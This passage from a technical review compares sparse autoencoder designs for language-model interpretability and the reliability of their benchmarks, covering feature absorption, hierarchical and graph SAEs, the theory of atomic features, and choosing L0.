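BatchTopK's designers argued that TopK is too rigid because inputs contain different numbers of features. The number does vary in these data, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 around the average of 20, yet TopK did far better than BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on every input leaves training fewer ways to settle on a wrong solution. If so, the flexibility that improves BatchTopK's curve also makes it easier to reconstruct inputs from the wrong features.

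TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B. The group compared ordinary SAEs on that model with three restricted kinds. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept its random encoder directions. The third, called "soft-frozen", could change its decoder directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table gives the results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, in that order, at an L0 of 160.

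| Training | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.62 |

The two fully trained designs differ by 0.02 on sparse probing and score the same on RAVEL. Changing only the random starting weights shifted the probing scores by more than 0.02. Handicapped TopK SAEs also remained competitive with fully trained ones.

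The fidelity results count more heavily against the newer variants. Soft-frozen BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, whose dictionaries stay close to random, explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, the 2023 baseline. Changing the activation function can therefore be enough to match the baseline's fidelity without a well-trained dictionary, so higher fidelity than the baseline is not evidence of a better dictionary.

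But these handicaps are less severe than they sound. A soft-frozen latent can still learn a good deal about a feature, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the latent that absorbed "starts with S" on "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 to that feature. The SAE with a frozen decoder could still train its encoder, which alone determines when latents fire and therefore the probing score.

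Full training also helped more often than the phrase "match fully-trained SAEs" in the paper's abstract suggests. Across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The experiment shows that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that a variant has found the model's features, especially when other variants score almost the same. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from training.

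### Can the measures tell good SAEs from bad ones?

Chanin, who had helped to identify both absorption and hedging, checked six of the benchmark's measures in 2026 by scoring the same JumpReLU SAE five times with different random seeds. The smallest reliable difference between two SAEs was less than 0.01 on RAVEL's combined score and on a new version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. TPP was much noisier. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083.

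A worse problem for SCR and TPP was that, with 500 latents removed, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. With 10 latents removed, SCR scores still fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs tested.

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial data with known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. With 10 latents removed, TPP scores had no correlation (−0.03) with how closely a dictionary matched the true features. SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs had room to learn. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

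This removes much of the support that Matryoshka SAEs seemed to have. They had led on both measures, and TPP was the one that had apparently not guided their design. Noise probably doesn't explain the lead on SCR, since a margin of 30–40% is larger than the differences from reseeding when SCR removes 10 latents. But nobody knows what a high score means. The same doubt applies to the previous section's compromise between absorption and hedging, since TPP was one of the measures that favoured it.

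Single runs are also a poor way to rank similar designs. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE with different numbers of nested levels, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions more clearly than chance would: four measures of reconstruction, two forms of the new sparse probing, and RAVEL's combined score. On several others, including some settings of SCR and TPP, a different version scored best in each run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which supplied the artificial data, likewise describes benchmarks based on language models as too noisy to detect improvements in SAE design.

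Another reply is that these tests measure the wrong use of SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". Most of the tests above need labels, so they cover only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Many of these are broad categories such as professions, languages and first letters, for which Matryoshka's general latents should be especially useful. A variant could do badly on these tests and still be the best at finding unexpected concepts.

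This is a good reason not to dismiss a variant over its probing scores, but it doesn't support the variant either. That would require showing that one design discovers more real, previously unknown concepts than another.

Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL provides the clearest independent support for Matryoshka SAEs, since their designers had aimed to reduce absorption and had consulted sparse probing. Absorption and RAVEL results give some support to the gated, TopK, JumpReLU and p-annealing SAEs, but only in comparison with the ReLU SAE. That comparison supports their shared claim that the ordinary L1 penalty does harm, but doesn't favour any one of their remedies over the others. The advantages of JumpReLU over the gated SAE and of BatchTopK over TopK are still limited to fidelity, which their designers set out to improve.

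## Do variants built on a claim about how concepts are arranged predict more?

Most of the designs compared so far treat activations as sums of a few feature directions and differ in how they enforce sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs added a claim about hierarchies. Other groups started with a more specific claim about how models arrange their concepts and built an SAE to fit it, so they can already answer the first of the five questions. Such a claim should be a good source of predictions, because it can be false for reasons unrelated to the sparsity–fidelity curve.

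### What each encoder takes for granted

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE is built on a claim about how concepts are arranged, whether or not its designers intended one. They reason that a latent can stand for a single concept only if its *receptive field*, the set of activations on which it fires, covers the region where that concept occurs and avoids the regions of other concepts. The encoder limits the shapes a receptive field can have, so it also limits the concepts a single latent can capture.

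A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary without bending it. Both designs therefore presuppose that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation is also among the k largest, so its receptive field can consist of several wedges that spread out from a point. TopK presupposes that concepts differ in direction. Because it uses k latents for every input, it also presupposes that all concepts vary along the same number of dimensions.

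Earlier studies had suggested that real models break these assumptions. For example, they found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while the distinction between true and false statements seemed to take only one. Hindupur and colleagues built data that broke each assumption and predicted which encoders would fail.

Their first dataset has six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters lie 60 degrees apart and alternate between a distance of 1 and a distance of 3 from the centre. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so any straight line that has a near cluster on one side also has at least one far cluster on that side. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent that covers a near cluster will therefore be wrong at least half the times it fires. As predicted, the best latents of both designs had an F1 score of 1 on a far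 cluster and at most 0.5 on a near one.

TopK should have isolated both near and far clusters, because the clusters all lie in different directions. Its best few latents did about equally well on the two, but rather poorly overall. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the latents may have varied in quality. Even so, TopK failed to isolate the concepts although its assumption held, so a good match between encoder and data isn't enough.

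The second dataset has five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, and the clusters vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and reached 80% in almost all cases.

The result for ReLU is close to a mathematical truth. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, later proved that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from the rest if and only if the smallest convex region around the concept does not touch the closed convex region around everything else. They also proved that several latents firing together can isolate some concepts that no single latent can. The near clusters are concepts of this kind, so a ReLU SAE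 could represent one through a combination of latents and still fail a test that scores latents one at a time.

Two further tests used activations that were not designed to break the assumptions. One set came from a small transformer trained on an artificial, English-like grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The other came from the vision model DINOv2, with ten image classes as the concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU isolated some parts of speech and some image classes much better than others, and TopK needed a different k for each part of speech. These results are better evidence than the cluster results because the concepts in these networks could have been arranged in a way that suited the encoders.

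### An encoder that measures distance

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE without these two assumptions, called SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype, w, which is a point in activation space, and its score depends on how close the input is to that point:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-s\lVert x - w_1\rVert_2^2,\; \ldots,\; -s\lVert x - w_n\rVert_2^2\big)$$

Here s is a trained scale. Sparsemax adds the same amount to every score and sets negative results to zero. The amount is whatever makes the outputs sum to 1. For example, scores of −0.1, −0.3 and −2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active latents can range from one, for an input near a single prototype, to dozens, for an input among many prototypes.

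SpaDE's best latents perfectly isolated the near clusters, the far clusters and the parts of speech. On the images, SpaDE had the best latents for all ten classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and gas pumps.

SpaDE's design changes the hard core of SAE research, which holds that concepts are directions, as well as the protective belt. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points, whose reconstructions are weighted averages of dictionary entries. SpaDE belongs to the second group because its activations sum to 1.

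The evidence for such a large change is weak, because the concepts in all these tests are mutually exclusive. For example, no image in the set shows both a French horn and a gas pump. Superposition is a theory about features that occur together, as when one token in a language model is French, begins with S and belongs to a headline. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and their main tests include no large language model.

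Absorption, the best-studied fault in language-model SAEs, also has a different cause. In the absorption study, linear probes, which use a flat boundary, identified first letters better than any latent did. The geometry that JumpReLU assumes was therefore present, but JumpReLU latents still missed words.

### Taking features out one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) takes its claim from work on language models by Kiho Park and colleagues. Park's group had found that the directions for a general concept and for its special cases tend to be perpendicular, while concepts at the same level of a hierarchy can overlap. The direction for "animal" might then be perpendicular to those for "dog" and "cat", which might be close to each other. Costa and colleagues call this pattern *conditional orthogonality*. Researchers usually justify SAEs by assuming instead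 that all feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

Their design, the MP-SAE, uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit and has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder r, and repeats two steps:

$$i = \arg\max_j \; d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_i \cdot r)\,d_i$$

Matching pursuit first picks the latent whose decoder direction best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. Suppose that "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "cat" has (0.8, 0.6), and that the activation is (1, 0). An encoder that projects the activation onto both directions at once gives the cat latent a value of 0.8, unless a bias suppresses it. Matching pursuit picks "dog" and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the cat latent stays inactive.

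Costa and colleagues first tested the MP-SAE on the artificial tree of 20 features from the Matryoshka paper. Their only change was to vary the correlation between the directions of features with the same parent, from 0 to 0.9. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but then made siblings point away from each other. The MP-SAE recovered the whole structure exactly at correlations of 0 and 0.3, but only part of it at 0.6. At 0.9, every design did badly.

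This experiment shows that the MP-SAE works when the claim it is built on is true, but it can't show that the claim is true of any trained network, because the group put the structure into the data. Hindupur and colleagues also put the clusters into their data, so their result has the same limitation.

On four vision models, the MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than older designs at the same L0. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than theirs, but the latents it used on any one input overlapped less. The group found the same pattern in a language model of about a million parameters trained on children's stories. We would expect this if models arrange concepts as Park's group described. However, the MP-SAE subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, which discourages it from using overlapping latents together regardless of how the model arranges concepts.

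Another result was less closely tied to the original claim. The MP-SAE's reconstruction keeps improving as it takes more steps, even past the number used in training, whereas a TopK SAE's gets worse when it uses more latents than it did in training. Gao and colleagues had needed Multi-TopK, with a hand-chosen weighting, to fix this problem. The MP-SAE avoids it by design, since each step subtracts a latent's best-fitting contribution, which can never increase the error.

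Second, Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's representations of both images and captions. Most latents in older designs responded only to images or only to text, while many of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both. The group suggests that the first few steps remove whatever is specific to images or text, so that later steps find what the two share. This explanation is plausible, but the claim about hierarchies did not predict the result.

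In an outside test, *SynthSAEBench*, the MP-SAE reconstructed the data well but did not learn the true features. The benchmark contains 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of these features belong to hierarchies, so the MP-SAE should have done well if it handles hierarchies well. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the data poorly, but its latents best matched the true features. An earlier comparison by Chanin found a similar pattern on language models, where the MP-SAE reconstructed well but scored poorly on Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark.

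For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions of two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also the direction (0.71, 0.71). When both features are active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1), and the third direction matches it best. Matching pursuit picks the latent for that direction, reconstructs the activation almost perfectly in one step, and misses both features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a more flexible encoder can easily exploit such chance overlaps.

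The benchmark tests the claim only partly, because siblings in it have no special tendency to overlap. Costa and colleagues had also warned that their method might work badly on some kinds of data, and said they were not proposing a superior SAE. Still, the benchmark was the first large test with known hierarchies that they had not designed, and the MP-SAE had a better curve but did not learn better features.

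### One latent for two opposites

The main SAE designs need two latents for opposites that share a direction, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", as with the paired high-frequency latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) lets a single latent take both signs.

Their latent measures the activation along its decoder direction and sets values near zero to zero. With thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5, values of 2, 0.2 and −1.5 become 2, 0 and −1.5. As in the gated SAE, a penalty applies only to whether the latent fires, so it doesn't shrink the nonzero values.

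The claim that opposites share a direction implies a saving that can be calculated. If a fraction p of features come in opposite pairs, an SAE that needed H latents should now need only

$$H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

If every feature had an opposite, a sign-aware SAE would need only half as many latents. The group compared sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768, at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the two kinds explained nearly the same share of variance, with differences between −0.008 and +0.022, and the sign-aware SAEs had far fewer dead latents.

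This apparently successful prediction can't support the claim that distinguishes the two designs, because gated SAEs also explained about as much of the variance at half the width. Judging by the group's figures, its gated SAEs with 16,384 latents explained at most about 0.001 less of the variance than the wider ones, and at one site about 0.009 more.

Dead latents help explain why. At one site in Pythia-1B, 73% of the wide gated SAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.4% of the narrower sign-aware SAE's at the same level of recovered loss. The wide SAE therefore had about 8,800 live latents, and the narrower one had about 16,300. At the residual stream of the same model, where the two kinds of narrow SAE had similar shares of dead latents, their explained variance differed by only 0.0001.

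The group also tested the claim directly in a blinded audit. Judges looked at what activated each side of a latent and decided whether they could name opposite meanings for the two sides. Many latents fired with both signs, but the two signs rarely had opposite meanings such as "high" and "low". The same was true of pairs of latents in gated SAEs that pointed in nearly opposite directions.

A latent can use both signs without representing opposites, because packing two unrelated features into one latent saves space. If the two features never occur together and their directions are exactly opposite, sharing a latent loses nothing. If their directions are perpendicular, the shared latent loses half of what it should reconstruct, but training may still produce this arrangement when latents are scarce.

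One result favours the claim. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a single signed latent up or down, the model's behaviour shifted in opposite ways, which did not happen with pairs of "opposite" latents from an ordinary SAE. This suggests that the model uses some of these directions both ways, even if people can't name them. But the claim's risky prediction about meaning mostly failed, and the group accordingly describes signed latents mainly as a way to save capacity and limits what it claims about interpretability.

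### Features with more than one parent

Muchane and colleagues' SAE, described earlier, and two later designs arrange latents in trees, where each specific latent has one general parent. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) claim that some features need several parents. Their adaptive graph SAE alternates between finding relations among its latents and retraining the latents to fit those relations.

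For each child latent, it considers complete sets of possible parents, including the empty set. A set must pass three tests. Its members must be active together on most inputs where the child is active. Their combined contribution must resemble the child's more closely than any rival set's does. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents already provide, which rules out mere copies.

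The SAE then uses the relations it has found to undo absorption. Suppose a child latent's direction is p + c, where p is its parent's direction. The method splits the two and transfers p to the parent latent. The reconstruction stays the same, but the parent now fires where it should. The method then adds latents for parts of the activations that the dictionary still misses, works out all the relations again, and repeats the cycle until little changes.

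The method recovered every parent set on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. Two tree-based SAEs recovered two of the eight single-parent sets and none of the two-parent sets, which their design rules out. An ordinary SAE also learned all 24 features perfectly, so learning a good dictionary didn't require knowing the graph. The group had built its claim into the data, as with the MP-SAE's tree.

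On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the finished SAE had about 30,700 latents. About 65% had no relations, 18% had one parent and 5% had several. One latent, for appellants in lawsuits, had three parents, which covered the language of appeals, forms of words such as "appeal", and the parties to a case. All three parents fired together on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired and on only six other tokens, although each often fired without the child.

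This claim, too, came from a known failure. Bussmann and colleagues had already seen latents with several parents in Matryoshka SAEs, and the designers of the tree-based SAEs had acknowledged that one parent might be too few, so finding some of these latents in Gemma was no surprise. The important question is whether the relations pass tests that the method didn't use to select them.

Shen and colleagues found that 97% of the adaptive graph SAE's relations with several parents remained predictive on new text, compared with 35% for the best rival method. But the adaptive graph SAE's relations were selected using similar tests on other text, which gave it an advantage. A blinded language model also judged whether the relations made sense in words, and its judgements were not used in training. It accepted 75% of the multi-parent relations, compared with 58% when the group searched for the same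 kinds of relation among the latents of an ordinary SAE. This gives the claim some independent support, although the margin is much smaller.

Absorption was 9%, compared with 51% in an ordinary SAE and 13% in a Matryoshka SAE, but the group had set out to reduce it. Applying the transfer step just once to an already trained SAE reduced absorption from 42% to 28%. The first of the three tests may limit what one pass can do, because a parent that never fires when its child does will fail that test.

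The group also reports a result they did not expect. For each of the 26 letters, they took the latent that best detected words beginning with it. Switching this latent off changed the model's answer by an average of 3.91 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens), compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. Switching it on also had a larger effect than in an ordinary SAE, and both effects were larger for 21 of the letters. Neither extra training nor rescaling the decoder reproduced the gain.

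Nobody had aimed at this gain, so it is use-novel. But it concerns first letters, the same concepts used to measure absorption. If a first-letter latent no longer misses words such as "short", switching it off should have a larger average effect. At least part of the gain may therefore reflect reduced absorption, which the Matryoshka SAE achieves without a graph. A comparison with Matryoshka latents, or with concepts that have several parents, would show whether the graph itself makes latents more effective.

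### A penalty aimed at the faults

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, began with splitting and absorption themselves. Their diagnosis is that L1 penalties and TopK limits look at one input at a time, so nothing makes an SAE represent a concept with the same latent on different inputs. They add a penalty that looks across a whole batch. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds

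$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big)$$

where Zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations over the batch and ρᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. The length of such a list is the square root of the sum of its squares, so it grows more slowly than the sum that an L1 penalty uses.

The earlier example of absorption shows the difference this makes. Take a batch of five inputs, four containing only p and one containing p + c. If the decoder directions have length 1, the two solutions cost:

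| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 1.41 = 5.41 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 2.24 + 1 = 3.24 | 2 + 1.41 = 3.41 |

The L1 penalty favours absorption, whereas the sum of lengths favours separate latents. The sum alone doesn't fully separate them, since in this example it is lowest when the child has taken over a third of p. The weight ρ² further favours separation because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

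Jin and colleagues describe the result as a theoretical guarantee that holds under a condition. Roughly, absorption must already exceed a level that depends on how strongly the parent fires alone compared with the child's own part. Of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked in their trained SAEs, 88.1% met the condition, and the rest had little absorption. The check is useful evidence that the derivation applies to real SAEs, but it tests a premise of the repair rather than a new consequence.

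The C²R paper lists as its contributions the diagnosis, the penalty, and less splitting and absorption without a loss of fidelity. Splitting and absorption are the faults C²R was designed to remove, so reducing them isn't a new kind of fact. Preserving fidelity avoids a known drawback of Matryoshka training, which makes C²R a better tool if the result holds up, but it isn't a new kind of fact either. So far, C²R resembles the earlier example of a carefully derived penalty that only fixes a known fault, which is ad hoc by Lakatos's standard but not by Schindler's.

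C²R nevertheless depends on a claim about how concepts are arranged. Jin and colleagues treat similar decoder directions as a sign that two latents are redundant, because they expect distinct features to be nearly perpendicular. Costa and colleagues began from the opposite finding, that concepts at the same level often overlap. If "dog" and "cat" have similar directions, the penalty should tend to merge them, because two latents that each fire at strength 1 on a different input have a combined length of 2, while a single latent that fires on both inputs has a length of 1.41. C²R therefore implies that models give related but distinct concepts clearly different directions, which someone could test on a language model without measuring splitting or absorption.

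## Has any theory of these faults predicted something not yet observed?

A theory of a fault, unlike a repair, should predict what happens in conditions that nobody has tried. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg derived that if a language model builds its representations from a fixed stock of features, a general latent that disappears as an SAE grows should come back when the SAE grows further. Splitting and absorption had generally got worse as dictionaries widened, and many researchers had instead expected wider SAEs to keep breaking general latents into specific ones.

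### From one postulate to three predictions

The theory starts from an exact version of what an earlier section called the hard core of SAE research. A model's representation of an input x is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where the columns of A are M fixed directions of length 1, and z(x) lists how strongly each of the M features is present. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions may overlap, but no combination of up to 2K of them may come close to cancelling out, so f(x) determines z(x). The group calls these features *atomic*.

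Their first theorem is that no other dictionary can reproduce f exactly with fewer active features per input than this description uses, and that one with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many at once on some inputs. The theorem assumes that every combination of K features occurs, which can't be true of concepts that exclude each other. The theorems behind the tests have weaker assumptions, mainly that no feature almost always accompanies another.

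Real SAEs have far fewer latents than M, and the *recovery principle* covers these. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents, a sparsity of K and a nearly optimal reconstruction error recovers feature i whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. Since T(m) falls as m grows, a wider SAE meets this condition for every feature that a narrower one does, and for some rarer features too.

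Two predictions follow directly. Many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger SAE, and SAEs trained on different texts should share latents for the features that are common in both. The third prediction needs a separate theorem because a child feature occurs only when its parent does. Under that theorem, which covers families of one parent and two children, a large enough SAE has a latent that fires with the parent and others that fire with each child.

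Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the theorems, but their guarantee covers few features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) shrinks roughly as 1/m, and the guarantee covers about √(m/C) features. Even if C were 1, that would be only 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents. In the group's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. The theory therefore predicts that some latents persist, but not how many, so only an almost complete turnover would have refuted it.

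### How a lost latent could return

Peng and colleagues explain the return with a small example. A model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about pets concerns one of the two animals. An SAE with only one latent for these features does best to learn a direction close to "pet", and the latent fires on all the texts. With two latents, it does best to learn the mixed directions "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", which the group calls *molecules*. Neither fires on all the texts, so the general latent seems to have vanished. With three latents, the SAE can learn each feature separately, and a general latent reappears.

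The two-latent solution also needs only one active latent per text, while the three-latent solution needs two. A tight limit on active latents could therefore preserve the molecules even in a very wide SAE. So the splitting in this example could come from too few latents or too low an L0, and widening the SAE alone should bring the parent back only if the cause is too few latents.

The theorem about families also depends on how strong the features are. If a parent has strength z₁ and direction a₁, and its child has strength z₂ and direction a₂, we can regroup their sum as

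$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 - z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_1 + a_2)$$

The right-hand side is absorption. An SAE can implement it exactly only if the parent is always at least as strong as the child, because latents can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be stronger, which rules this solution out. In the toy model from the original absorption study, parent and child had equal strength. Absorption then reconstructs every input perfectly, so bringing the parent back in a wider SAE would not reduce the error. The third prediction is therefore riskier than the other two, because a language model might not meet the assumption.

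### Tests at nine widths

The group trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. The SAE widths ranged from 512 to 131,072, doubling at each step, and k rose with width from 32 to 64 and then 128.

To test the first prediction, they counted a latent as persistent if every larger SAE contained a latent with a similar decoder direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). As a control, they retrained some of the smaller SAEs with k = 128 and compared them with the same larger ones.

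| Width | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 43% | 51% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 59% | 69% | 64% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% |

These matches aren't due to chance, because random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular. But 0.7 is a lenient threshold for telling parents from children. A parent direction p and an absorbing child's direction p + c have a similarity of 0.71, so a general latent in a small SAE could count as matched by a specific latent that had replaced it. The group guarded against this by also comparing when latents fire. At a width of 4,096, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher with those of at least one latent in every larger SAE. The lenient threshold therefore explains only a modest part of the result.

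The recovery principle also predicts that the latents that persist should be those for common features. In SAEs with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. This is a more specific success than the overall percentages, but we would also expect it if latents simply become more accurate with more examples.

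For the second prediction, the group trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal components analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15% and mostly close to zero. PCA is a weak baseline because it has only 3,072 or 4,096 directions and must keep them perpendicular, while each SAE latent had 16,384 candidates to match. An older clustering method with as many directions as the SAE would have been a harder test. The mixtures also overlapped, since one contained all the data in the other four.

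The third test used categories with known parents and children: first letters and two-letter prefixes, continents and countries, and the ranks of biological classification from kingdom to genus. For each category, the group chose the latent that best detected it in half of the data and calculated its F1 score on the other half. The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies. For continents, the group had to include a question asking which continent the city was in, because no SAE could reliably detect the continent without it.

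The group also found the predicted return of a latent that fires on most words starting with A. With 512 latents, the latent for these words fired on 88–100% of the words with each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best latent still fired on all the "ah" words, but on only 24–39% of the words with each of the other prefixes. With 131,072 latents, the best latent again fired on 93–100% of the words with each prefix.

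However, the dip disappeared when the group gave the smaller SAEs the same k as the largest ones. The medium-sized SAEs had lost the general latent because they could activate too few latents, not because they were too narrow. Peng and colleagues report this and suggest that splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active latents. The surprising prediction came true in the first set of runs, but not because of the increase in width. The more general claim still holds that a large SAE with a suitable k can represent parents and children together.

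Even that claim hasn't been tested on the kind of activations in which earlier studies measured absorption, which were one vector per token from inside a language model. The group names the residual stream as a natural next step. That test would be demanding, because the irreducible loss that Gao and colleagues found suggests that the postulate is at best approximately true there.

If the postulate fails, more width may not help. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two features, each a spread-out cloud of points. A random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower L1-penalised loss than the best dictionary with two. On such data, the loss favours continued splitting of features as an SAE gets wider.

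### When L0 is too low

More than a year earlier, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, had traced incorrect latents to L0 with a different argument. They argue that L0, which researchers usually treat as a free choice, has a correct value equal to the average number of features present in the activations, and that an SAE with a lower L0 will learn wrong directions.

To see why, take two perpendicular features, a and b, each with strength 1 when present. Suppose that 20% of inputs contain only a, 20% only b, 20% both, and the rest neither. An SAE has a latent for each feature but may activate only one per input. With the correct directions, it leaves out one feature whenever both are present, for a squared error of 1. Now rotate the first latent's direction towards b by an angle θ. The average error becomes

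$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

For a small angle θ (in radians), the rotation adds about θ² to the error on inputs with a alone and removes about 2θ from the error on inputs with both, so some rotation always lowers the overall error. The error is lowest at about 32 degrees, where it falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and the decoder direction of the latent for a is 0.85a + 0.53b. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

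The first experiment used five features with a true L0 of 2. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. A second SAE started at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a component of it with the same sign as the correlation. If two features are negatively correlated in real text, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

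In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 got every latent wrong, while one with an L0 of 18 still learned many correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88. The correct SAE would therefore have looked worse than the trained one on a sparsity–fidelity plot. Such plots are the main evidence for most of the variants, so this is a serious problem for that evidence, at least at low L0.

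Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11.

Since nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic. Latents that mix in pieces of the same features become more alike, so one can compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

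$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

In the toy model, the similarity was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The two researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same L0.

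The diagnostic uses no labels, unlike the probing tasks, so the agreement links two quantities that we can measure independently. This is confirmed excess content, with some reservations. Earlier studies had already found that SAEs with a low L0 do worse on such tasks, so only the location of the peak was new. The toy model also predicted a minimum, but on Gemma the curve had a long flat stretch, and the pair used the bend just before the sharp rise instead. They seem to have chosen that rule after seeing the curves. They recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values.

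### How much blame does the architecture deserve?

Both theories attribute some of the faults to the settings of SAEs rather than their design. Peng and colleagues suggest that large SAEs with a suitable k need built-in hierarchies less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, and their results suggest that comparisons at such values partly measure how well each design performs with too few active latents.

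This affects the best-known result for Matryoshka SAEs, their reduced absorption, which Bussmann and colleagues measured at an L0 of 40. In the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the diagnostic for BatchTopK SAEs was lowest at an L0 of about 200. The old ReLU SAE fits this pattern, since its best SAEBench result, on sparse probing, came at an L0 above 200.

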